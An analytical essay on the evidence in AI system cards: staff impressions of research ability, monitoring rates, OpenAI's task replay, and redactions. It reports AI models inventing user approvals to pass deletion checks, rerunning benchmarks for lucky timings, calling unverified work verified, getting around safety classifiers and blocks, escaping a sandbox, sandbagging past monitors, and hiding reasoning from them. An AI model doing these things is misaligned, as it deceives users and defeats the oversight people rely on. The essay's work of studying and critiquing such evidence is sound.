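Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made the judgement on Mythos Preview after talking with employees and observing how research was done and how fast it advanced. The card does not report how many employees the officer talked with, which teams they were on or what the officer asked them.

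Anthropic calls the decision informed but admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible." This is because the model does very well on any task that is clear and easy to check enough to serve as a formal test, while its remaining weaknesses appear in vaguer work. For example, a researcher may have to decide which of six half-promising ideas deserves a month of computing time. That decision has no known correct answer to check against, and a bad choice may look reasonable for weeks.

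People who work alongside a colleague can form a sound opinion of that colleague's judgement, and employers often make decisions based on such opinions. But outsiders reading the system card cannot talk to the employees or watch the research. They have to trust one person's interpretation of this evidence, and that person works for the company that built the model.

The officer's judgement also affects the second way to cross the threshold. Anthropic accepts that a model might greatly speed up research through a few narrow abilities without being able to replace most researchers, but considers this unlikely by default. It argues that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic acceleration would take either abilities broad enough to replace many senior researchers or an extreme ability in some core area of AI research. Anthropic expects the latter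 to be "readily apparent on a qualitative basis." It had other evidence about the pace of progress, but this step of the argument again depends on staff noticing what the model can do.

### Three failures from daily work

Anthropic published the three failures mentioned earlier to show what the judgement was based on. It selected them from internal problem reports, and they come from different snapshots.

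In the first, an employee asked the model to write a tutorial on adapting optimizations for one kind of chip to another. The model produced a long document with interactive figures, and the employee caught four errors over 38 turns. The tutorial's central argument did not apply to the models Anthropic runs. The employee asked for fact-checking twice and still found mistakes afterward. One check turned up four more bugs, including a function the model had invented. Later, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished.

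In the second, an employee asked whether Anthropic's API rejects two user messages in a row. The model said it did not, and made up an explanation for code that seemed to assume it did. The model then reversed itself, citing outdated documentation from memory. When the employee told it to run a test, a single request showed that its first answer had been right.

In the third failure, the model made a piece of code faster, then ran about 160 more experiments in which it repeatedly timed identical code to try to get a better result. Most of these experiments had names like "grind" and "finalgrind," and the model's notes include "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement." The model put the typical time at about 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as a new best, which is 1.4% faster and about two standard deviations from the typical result. If the timing errors follow a normal distribution,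 between three and four runs in 160 would be at least that fast by chance.

These cases support the officer's judgement better than a low test score would, because they show weaknesses that a test can hide. For example, a benchmark that records only the fastest time would reward the grinding. The model usually reached the right answer once somebody told it to check, but a replacement for a researcher would have to know when to check without being told.

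Anthropic does not think better prompting would have prevented the errors. Several full-time employees had been working on problems like these for months, and the company does not expect more persistent feedback or better elicitation to resolve them in general.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Like the incident accounts, these failures can illustrate a limit but don't show how often the model succeeds. Anthropic could publish the same excerpt whether the model botched one tutorial in three or one in 300, and a model with the lower failure rate might be more careful than most people.

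There is also no human comparison. Researchers also invent explanations and rerun benchmarks until they get a result they like, and three such episodes in six weeks of a company's work would not prove its staff incompetent. To judge whether the model could replace staff, a reader would need to know how often the model fails, how often staff fail at the same work, and how much effort it takes to catch each kind of mistake.

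It is also unclear whether the error makes the model look better or worse than it is. A search of problem reports finds only failures, which makes the model look worse. But it misses the failures that nobody spotted, which may be the most damaging.

The same card describes an outside test with more balanced results. The testers gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview a machine-learning task whose solution had never been published. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to develop and implement those four. The model missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time and partly because it misjudged the quality of its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

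Those weaknesses closely resemble those in the three excerpts, which makes the excerpts more credible as a description of the model. The model also had a large success in the test, which the excerpts omit. But the test covered only one task, and Anthropic notes that this task may have been unusually easy to automate because it had a clear goal and quick feedback.

### Claims of success that shrank

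Staff also made the early claims of major research contributions mentioned in the previous section. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit.

This is useful evidence that excited colleagues overrate a new model. Anthropic adds that its confidence about the size of a contribution grows over time. That is sensible, but the same applies to the overall judgement, which the officer had to make within about six weeks of the model's first internal use.

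Anthropic concedes that checking only positive claims creates a selection bias, and this bias could be large. In a hypothetical example, 20 contributions each deserve a score of 5, and staff guesses range from 1 to 9 but are right on average. If the company rechecks only the guesses above 7, every rechecked score will fall, even though staff as a group did not overrate the model. The follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey had the same flaw.

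Anthropic's two collections of examples from daily use therefore both tend to lower the estimate of the model's capability. One contains only failures, and the other contains only successes that might turn out to be smaller than they first appeared. To check whether the model's contributions have been overlooked, Anthropic could pick some recent advances that staff regard as human work and search the transcripts for where the main ideas came from. Its interviews with the people behind its recent advances do not provide this check, because those advances predate Mythos Preview.

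### A count of failures for Fable 5

Two months later, Anthropic partly fixed the problem in the card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version and had Claude search them for clear problems that seemed fixable and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. It grouped the results and published one example from each of five groups, along with the size of each group.

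| What the model did | Uses out of 886 | Share | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% | Called a software release healthy after checking for only one type of error |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% | Claimed to have tested a revenue report from end to end without running it |
| Worked around a block | 9 | 1.0% | Tried to list a person as the author of its code, so that the code would need one approval instead of two |
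| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% | Built a screenshot tool that risked disrupting the user's video meeting, although its notes named a better one |
| Invented details | 3 | 0.3% | Reported a security flaw based on a test it had not run |

Together the five groups cover at most 73 uses, or about 8%. A rate this low can still fit the claim that the model is not close to replacing anyone, because a job consists of many uses. A worker who presented a guess as fact almost every week would need a supervisor. If each use carries the same independent 4.6% risk of this error, someone who relies on the model 50 times a week has about a 91% chance of encountering it at least once that week.

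The counts include only what Claude flagged, and Claude may overlook the kinds of errors it makes itself. Searching for problems that seem fixable also makes the deepest ones less likely to be found. In the survey on Mythos Preview, staff complained about the model's taste and its grasp of the organization's priorities, and none of the five groups covers either. A transcript in which the model competently does what it was told cannot show whether it would have chosen the right task.

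Anthropic also addressed the missing successes. It used a model to score sessions by the value of the work, then described four near the median for research, research engineering or ordinary engineering. In one, Claude translated a set of safety test prompts into six languages and solved an access problem along the way. It also overwrote another Claude session's change and described its work as verified, although it had changed the code since the last run. All four sessions mostly succeeded, but a person had chosen each task and had to correct Claude in two of them.

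That is the best support Anthropic has published for a judgement based on daily use. Readers can see what an ordinary session looks like, what goes wrong and roughly how often, and can disagree with the company about whether this is close to a researcher's job.

### The same judgement with less evidence

For Fable 5.1 and its twin, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again collected cases in which the model fell short of skilled researchers, but chose to describe the weaknesses in general terms rather than quote any of the cases. According to Anthropic, the model often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is, fails to verify important claims and ignores key instructions. It also sometimes keeps repeating an action that isn't working.

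Anthropic found fewer reckless actions than before and attributes the decline to both better alignment and tighter controls on what the model can do, so only part of the improvement comes from the model itself. The largest remaining group of related problems involves the model destroying its own work. Anthropic does not publish the size of this group, so readers cannot compare it with the groups in the Fable 5 card. They also cannot check the claim that the weaknesses are "more modest" than those of some earlier models.

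In its update on alignment risk, Anthropic treats its evidence on Mythos 5.1 as somewhat weaker than its August evidence on Mythos 5, because the newer model had seen less internal use. It makes no such allowance in the section on AI research, where daily use is the most important evidence.

METR's contribution to the card partly makes up for this. In METR's own tests, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement and open-ended reasoning. METR noted that this matched the impressions of the Anthropic researcher it had interviewed. METR's assessment is not fully independent, because it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, but the test results came from METR rather than from the people whose impressions they support.

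### CoBench and the staff who disagreed with it

CoBench is the internal engineering test mentioned earlier. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on it, although staff considered Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. The model being tested receives a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A grader model then checks its answer against the cause the engineers identified.

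Anthropic suggests that the lower score may be an artifact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations for the same budget of text. This is plausible, since an engineer can tell a model to keep looking, while the test grades whatever the model submits. But staff presumably knew which model was newer, and people tend to expect a newer model to be better. The company's capability index doesn't show clearly which model is more capable, because Mythos 5.1 leads by 161.98 to 160.73 and each score has a confidence interval about ten points wide.

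The impression from everyday use may well be right about which model helps an engineer more, but the test should take precedence in judging whether a model could replace the engineer. A model that stops investigating too soon unless somebody pushes it has a real defect if nobody will be there to push. A blind trial would be better than either the impression or the test. Anthropic could give engineers both models under neutral names for a week and ask which one they would keep.

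Anthropic is more willing to trust CoBench as further evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace its research staff. It believes that a model able to do so would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The shortfall may be reliable even if the ranking is not, because a quirk that reverses two close scores would not necessarily explain a large gap. Anthropic also does not think the shorter investigations affected the score much.

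It is less clear what would happen if a model passed 85%. Anthropic treats this score as the minimum for a replacement, so passing it would only remove one argument against substitution, and the decision would still depend on daily use. Something similar has already happened with Anthropic's older research tasks, which became too easy and which the company did not run for Mythos 5.1. A test can therefore confirm the staff's impression, but Anthropic has not named a result that would overturn it.

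The company could instead describe in advance what daily work would look like if a model had crossed the threshold. For example, it might say that it will reconsider once a model has run three research projects, each a month long and started from a one-page brief, and senior staff who don't know who did the work rate the results as highly as their colleagues' projects. This example is invented and somewhat arbitrary, but with a criterion like it, staff would know what to look for and readers could tell whether it had been met.

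### The threshold announcement of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," and expressly not on its observations of current models. An earlier version of the prospectus had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

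Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 one day before the announcement. In it, the company wrote that it did not consider the new model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. That is correct, but it makes the card a poor guide to the company's position. Someone who read only the card would have missed the more important finding, announced a day later.

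Daily use could not have led to this announcement, because staff cannot report on models that do not exist yet. It is also a poor measure of the pace of research, because an engineer may know that a model saved them an afternoon of work without knowing whether the whole company is moving faster than it would without AI.

Outside reviewers had already questioned the earlier findings on this point. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The same day, METR published its assessment of how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic, and warned that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

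Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as about 1.9×, and possibly as much as 3×. He rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. He also describes the company's judgements on small changes in risk as "a function of vibes," because it gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He asks what higher score on the biological tests in the same card would have triggered the next threshold, a question that applies equally to daily use.

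METR's estimate also weakens Anthropic's April argument that a model was unlikely to accelerate research dramatically unless it could replace many senior researchers or had some extreme talent that staff would easily notice. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers. If AI had nevertheless nearly doubled the pace of research by October, then a model's inability to replace researchers is weak evidence that research isn't accelerating. Stronger unreleased models might explain part of the difference, since the Fable 5.1 card mentions two that Anthropic has no plans to release.

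Anthropic also uses early experience with its models to market them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public launch page, lists what the new model achieved in testing before release. The model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic selected these successes to attract customers, just as it selected the failures excerpted in the Mythos Preview card to illustrate a limit. Another random sample of sessions, like the one for Fable 5, would tell a reader more about how the model performs on an ordinary day.

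## Rates from automated monitoring of internal use

A careful search of 886 everyday uses will probably miss something that a model does once in a million outputs. Anthropic uses automated monitoring to find behavior that rare and publishes the results as rates. The Mythos Preview card, for example, reports that earlier versions were clearly dishonest in "less than 0.0002% of completions," or fewer than one in 500,000. Such rates look more precise than any other informal evidence in the cards, but an outsider cannot convert them into a number of incidents.

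### From a stored session to a published rate

When an employee asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may produce hundreds of completions as it reads files, runs commands and reports back. The company stores this text and a monitoring model reads it afterward, so this monitoring is called "offline." It is separate from auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool that checks commands as the model issues them and can block them.

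The company first decides how much of the stored text to monitor. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic monitored about a tenth of the model's coding actions. For Fable 5, it monitored "most internal traffic." The Fable 5.1 card mentions "internal traffic" without giving a share. A rate applies only to what the company monitored, which may not include its most sensitive projects.

The monitoring model then flags records that seem to show misbehavior. People can check these flags, which matters because the model may flag a deletion as reckless when the user requested it. Anthropic says its rates come from an "automated offline pipeline," and its cards do not report how many flags people checked.

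Finally, the company sorts the cases into groups and divides the size of each group by the number of completions it monitored. If 300 out of 10 million completions involved getting around a restriction, the rate would be 0.003%, which Anthropic would presumably publish as "less than 0.01%."

### The same ceiling for four models

Anthropic has published a ceiling of 0.01% for at least four models.

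| Model | Under 0.01% of completions | Under a lower ceiling | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Getting around restrictions; giving subagents looser permissions than the user probably intended | Clear dishonesty (0.0002%); unauthorized data transfer (0.0002%) | None in the monitoring section |
| Mythos 5 | Getting around restrictions; reading instructions as broader permission than they gave; security-relevant fabrications | Workarounds that erased themselves (0.001%) | Comparable to Mythos Preview |
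| Opus 5 | Getting around safety classifiers or network restrictions; trying to access a service illegitimately | None in the card's summary | Comparable to Mythos 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | Working around safety classifiers; working around broken security checks | Launching agents with permission checks off (0.001%); erratic but fairly harmless actions (0.001%) | Probably below Mythos 5 |

"Less than 0.01%" could mean 0.009% or 0.002%, so one model could misbehave more than four times as often as another and have the same published rate. Anthropic's comparisons must therefore depend on counts that it has not published. When Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5, readers cannot even check whether the rate is lower.

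The upper limits on reported rates give a rough minimum for the number of transcripts monitored. Anthropic found "clear instances" of Mythos Preview covering up wrongdoing at a rate below one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. The plural implies at least two cases, so if Anthropic divided cases by transcripts, it monitored more than two million. If the "few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment came from the same records, and "few dozen" means 36, their rate was below one per 55,000 transcripts. The total could also be 20 million, which would make that rate ten times lower.

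### Invented approvals

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card illustrates its rates with short accounts of single episodes. In one, an experiment needed computing power that another job was using, and deleting that job required the user's explicit approval. The model passed the check by attributing to the user a message they had never written, which began "Bypass limit for deletes please." The card mentions an approval message from the user, so the user may have agreed to something, but it does not quote the real message or describe the effects of the deletion.

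In another episode, a user told the model to "post" a code review. The model told a subagent, in a message presented as the user's, that the user had written the comments personally and did not want to confirm anything. Auto mode blocked the command. The published rates seem to include blocked attempts like this one, so they measure how often the model attempted such actions rather than how often it caused harm.

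A third episode shows that similar fabrications can be grouped differently. An employee had asked the model to count how many alerts in a row had received no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!" and then reset the count. Anthropic groups this case with the erratic, fairly harmless actions, whereas in the Fable 5 card it classed an invented user message confirming a change to an experiment as a security-relevant fabrication.

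Cases in which Claude models invent messages from people are spread across several groups, and Anthropic does not publish the counts needed to calculate how often they occur overall. That rate would be useful because early users of Fable 5 also complained informally that the model imagined their approval.

### Units, test traffic and changing safeguards

The choice of unit can change how common the same behavior appears. In the sample of 886 everyday uses of Fable 5, Anthropic found nine cases, or about 1%, in which the model worked around a block. In its monitoring, Anthropic found that the same model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, a rate at least 100 times lower.

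Both figures can be right if the average use contained more than about 100 completions, because the nine cases would then be spread over at least 90,000 completions. That is plausible, since one of the published excerpts from the sample runs past turn 480. The two searches may also have defined a workaround differently. A reader could easily take "less than 0.01%" to mean one bad session in 10,000, when the true figure might be closer to one in 100.

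Anthropic reports the frequency of behaviors in several different units in the Mythos Preview card. It gives rates per completion for most behaviors, but puts attempts to conceal a rule violation at under 0.001% of "interactions," a term it does not define, and clear cover-ups at under 0.0001% of transcripts. For the model's attempts to manipulate another model that was judging its work, Anthropic gives only a count, "fewer than 10." The upper limit for concealment is ten times the limit for clear cover-ups, but a reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the unit, the word "clear" or the behavior itself.

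These rates also combine different snapshots of the model. Anthropic found the listed behaviors in earlier versions of Mythos Preview and "to a lesser extent" in the final one, but did not calculate separate rates. The partners who received the final version therefore know only that its rate was probably lower than the combined rate.

Anthropic also pools transcripts of evaluations with those of ordinary work. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave would raise the combined rate, while thousands of routine benchmark questions would lower it. For example, if 80% of completions came from benchmarks with no misbehavior, and the model got around restrictions in 0.04% of the other 20%, which came from ordinary work, the combined rate would be 0.008%. The company could then report "less than 0.01%" even though the rate in ordinary work was four times that ceiling. Anthropic notes that at least one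 of the published episodes for Mythos 5 came from a capability evaluation.

Rates are also hard to compare between models because the company may change its safeguards in the meantime. For example, Anthropic added protections after Mythos Preview exposed confidential information, so a later model might expose such information less often without being more careful. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for Fable 5.1, which may distort users' wishes slightly more often when it instructs subagents. Changes to safeguards and to the subagents' own instructions could explain the increase.

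The monitor may have changed too. For Mythos Preview and Fable 5, Anthropic cites an April 2026 description of the monitoring system, but for Fable 5.1 it cites one from August.

### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

A monitor makes two kinds of mistakes: it flags innocent behavior and it misses real cases. With an estimate of how often it does each, a company can correct the flagged rate:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of real cases caught

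Multiplying the flag rate by the share of flags that are correct removes the false alarms. Dividing the result by the share of real cases that the monitor caught adds the cases it missed.

Suppose a company monitors 50 million completions for misbehavior and flags 4,000 of them, or 0.008%. Staff check 200 of the flags at random and find that 120 (60%) are correct, which suggests that about 2,400 of the 4,000 are. They also hide 50 known cases of misbehavior among the records, and the monitor catches 20 (40%). If the 2,400 correct flags are 40% of the real cases, there are about 6,000 real cases, or 0.012% of completions, and the monitor missed 3,600 of them. The company could accurately report that its monitor flagged "less than 0.01% of completions," although the true rate of misbehavior is above 0.01%.

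The estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 planted cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share caught is 26% to 55%, so even if the 60% is exact, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.009% to 0.018%. The monitor may also catch a larger share of planted cases than of real ones, especially if a model is trying to avoid notice.

Anthropic's published rates may already exclude false alarms. If so, the only remaining correction is for missed cases, which can only raise the rates.

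The share caught can also differ between models. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing a secret side task without detection, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a monitor caught 60% of an older model's misbehavior but only 45% of a newer one's, the flagged rate would fall by a quarter even if both models behaved equally badly. (Those two percentages are invented.)

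### OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks

A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) avoids several of these problems. It uses a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the same tasks.

The news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an OpenAI system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents the company uses internally. By September 2026, OpenAI had extended internal monitoring to all Astra traffic that involves tools, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. Rates from real use are hard to compare across models because staff may give a newer model harder work and more access, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

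For the simulation, OpenAI took past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, using only those that involved at least one tool and had enough stored data to reconstruct. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and had each model produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then rated each new turn for misbehavior from 0 to 4.

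Severity 3 means behavior that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to," such as deleting stored data without asking. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for failing code checks, and Astra gave it much broader permissions than the job required. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
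|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 54,218 | 54,218 |
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags (34 against 73). Because OpenAI gives the counts, readers can calculate how much of this difference could be chance. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/34 + 1/73), or about 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 69% for the reduction. This calculation treats the flags as independent. Using the same tasks for both models could narrow the interval, and having many tasks from the same project could widen it.

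OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter public summary, describes the result as "roughly half as many flags." That phrase would fit 34 flags against 73 and 3 against 6 equally well. With 3 against 6, the interval for the ratio would run from about an eighth to double, so the newer model might be worse.

The total also lets readers estimate each model's rate. Astra had 34 flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.043% to 0.088%. This rate is not comparable to Anthropic's lower figure of "less than 0.01%" because OpenAI counts tasks, each of which may involve many completions, and the two companies define misbehavior differently.

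Because the simulation replays only the last turn, it cannot show misbehavior that develops as a model works through a long task. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so it was not better in every way. OpenAI treats the results mainly as an additional signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

### Whether Astra recognized the simulation

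A model that recognizes a simulation may behave better in it than in real work. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, more than three times the rate for Sol. In the original traffic, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

OpenAI gives three reasons to trust the comparison. First, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Second, when OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from a pair, Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. OpenAI considers this test a better guide to awareness than the 9.6% figure. Third, models reasoned about grading or monitoring almost equally often in the simulation and in real use.

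The first reason addresses only awareness that Astra wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The second reason has a similar weakness, because Astra might notice flaws in the simulation that Sol overlooks.

A calculation can estimate how much hidden awareness would be needed to explain the result. This calculation assumes that neither model ever misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and that otherwise both misbehave equally often. If Sol recognized 2.8% of the tasks, Astra would have had to recognize about 55% to receive so few flags. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness in less than a fifth of that many tasks. The required share would be smaller if Astra was especially likely to recognize the tasks that offered a chance to misbehave.

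A rate as high as 55% is conceivable. Apollo Research found written signs of awareness in 41.1% of its tests of Astra, and in 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. But Apollo was referring to its own tests, which it designed to reveal deception and sabotage. Those tests are probably easier to recognize than an employee's old coding task.

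The monitor could also have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's, because it judges partly by a model's written reasoning. If its flags were equally accurate for both models, Astra would be no better than Sol only if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than 47% of its catch rate for Sol. For example, it might have caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 37% of Astra's.

A difference this large seems unlikely for the most visible kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI expects that a monitor would usually detect highly destructive actions even if it could not see the reasoning. Astra probably behaved better than Sol on these tasks, but the improvement may have been smaller than 53%.

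### What "no instance found" can establish

Anthropic ends the monitoring results in the cards for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with nearly the same list of behaviors it did not find: sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), overtly malicious actions, and strategic deception or evasion of oversight over long periods.

Finding no cases sets an upper limit on the true rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3 divided by the product of the number of completions monitored and the share of real cases the monitor catches. If a company found no cases in 10 million completions with a monitor that catches half of all cases, it could rule out a rate above 3 in 5 million, or 0.00006%. If the monitor caught only 1% of cases, the limit would be 0.003%, and 300 cases could have gone unnoticed. Both examples are hypothetical because Anthropic's cards do not give the totals or the shares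 caught.

The four findings on the list are therefore not equally strong. An overtly malicious action is easy to recognize, so finding none among millions of monitored records is good evidence that such actions are very rare. Sandbagging, however, can look exactly like an honest failure. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it. Transformer quotes OpenAI's assessment that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." That finding is about a different company's model and monitors, but it is a good reason not to be very reassured by the absence of sandbagging in Anthropic's results.

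Another reason long-term deception is hard to detect is that a scheme might span hundreds of completions that each look harmless, so a monitor that reads them separately could miss it. Opportunities for such deception are also closer in number to long projects than to completions, so a total of millions of completions would exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

Anthropic has some direct evidence that its monitoring works. In the exercise mentioned earlier, the monitoring detected harmful behavior by a deliberately misaligned model that the alignment audit had missed. More tests of this kind, with a separate result for each of the four behaviors, would show readers how much to trust each finding.

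The same reasoning applies to the final version of Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic found no clear cover-ups, compared with fewer than one per million transcripts for earlier versions. If the earlier rate was exactly one in a million and the final version was no better, a million transcripts would contain no cover-ups about 37% of the time. Finding none would be surprising only if Anthropic had at least around three million transcripts from the final version, and it did not publish how many it had.

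Even a reliable finding of zero applies only to the kind of situation the developer examined. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models attempted very difficult hacking problems in an environment that also contained an easier, forbidden target. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol launched a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra a different set of simulated hacking challenges, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether Astra would do the same on a real network. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures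 does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

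## What is left out of the card

An observation appears in a system card only after five steps. Someone notices the behavior and reports it, a person working on the card collects the report and chooses it over others, and the company clears it for release. Readers usually can't tell how many observations were left out.

### From behavior to print

Even serious behavior can go unnoticed. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models had unintended internet access, and in three cases they hacked real websites. (The search of 481 million transcripts described earlier found four incidents.) Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs.

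A person may also notice a problem without the news reaching anyone who acts on it. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about the risk of such an incident. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists this as a question Anthropic had not fully answered. An answer would show whether a warning was given and got lost, or whether the company needs better ways of noticing problems.

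Collection is limited by how much people can read. Mowshowitz summarizes figures from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on its automated monitoring of internal use. After the monitors flag possible misbehavior, a second stage cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two cases it also removed most of the genuine problems. Staff then read around 50 records of agents' work a week. At that rate, they would read about 300 records in six weeks, the length of time Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before publishing its card.

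In the last two stages, the company judges what is worth printing and what is safe to print. Even a case that passes both may lose its detail. Anthropic, for instance, described weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 without quoting any examples.

### A hypothetical count

Suppose that Model A deletes files without permission 200 times during internal use. Staff notice 25% of the deletions and report 20% of those they notice. The card's writers choose 10% of the reports. For simplicity, they collect every report, and the company clears every case they choose. The table compares this with a case where staff are twice as likely to notice a deletion and twice as likely to report one they notice. Model B behaves better than Model A and is used at the company with the more watchful staff. All the figures are invented.

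| | Model A | Model A, more watchful staff | Model B, more watchful staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Noticed | 50 (25%) | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Reported | 10 (20%) | 40 (40%) | 20 (40%) |
| Printed | 1 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

Model A's card now prints four cases instead of one, although the model's behavior has not changed. Model B deletes files half as often as Model A, but its card reports twice as many incidents as Model A's original card. Readers therefore cannot rank models by the number of anecdotes.

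Chance makes the comparison even less reliable. Each deletion in the first column has a 0.5% chance of appearing in the card. If those chances are independent, the problem has a 37% chance of being left out entirely.

Estimating the number of deletions from the card is no easier. A reader who knew only that each of the three stages passes between 10% and 50% of cases could infer only that one printed case represents, on average, between 8 and 1,000 deletions.

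Counting anecdotes would also reward companies for looking less hard and publishing less. Mowshowitz avoids this mistake. He found parts of the August Risk Report alarming but came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, because the company had disclosed much that it could have kept quiet. His opinion depends on the assumption that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it." Unlike a marked redaction, a silent omission leaves readers unaware that anything is missing.

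### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic (2025) said it removed passages from the public version of its pilot risk report if they would have directly increased the risk of misuse, or if they would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second test is sensible, but it leaves the company to weigh the public benefit against its own commercial interests. As a check, Anthropic showed the redacted text to METR and to an internal team that critiqued the report, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

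The misuse argument is easy to accept for details such as the method Mythos Preview used to escape its sandbox. The model misbehaved by publishing that method, and Anthropic would have repeated the leak by printing it in the card. The argument also applies to weaknesses in monitoring, because a precise list of what the monitors skip could help an employee, an intruder or a later model evade the monitoring. Critics use the same reasoning, as when Mowshowitz prefers not to explain in public why he doubts one of Anthropic's claims about deliberately engineered misalignment.

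Partners can also keep an observation out of a system card. The Fable 5.1 card omits two observations that Anthropic needed a third party's approval to publish. A partner may want to fix a weakness first, or may have promised its own clients confidentiality. But outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that Anthropic's own tests missed, so requiring their consent restricts one of the most useful sources of observations. Anthropic did disclose that the two observations existed, and could perhaps also have given their severity without identifying anyone.

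A developer also has good reason to leave out claims it cannot support. For example, the early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions would have misled readers if Anthropic had printed them unchecked. But this standard is hard to apply equally to every claim. Anthropic published its "qualitative sense" that Mythos 5.1 was more useful than a test suggested, without reporting how many people shared it. If a company prints reassuring impressions on that basis but requires proof of alarming ones, the card will be too favorable even if every sentence in it is true.

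Developers leave some material out of a card only to save work. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. It also says it may skip its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier. A short discussion can therefore mean that the answer would not change any decision, so it is not a sign that the company found nothing.

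### The redacted measures of faster research

The clearest example of withholding concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup but said it was below the 2× needed to cross its capability threshold.

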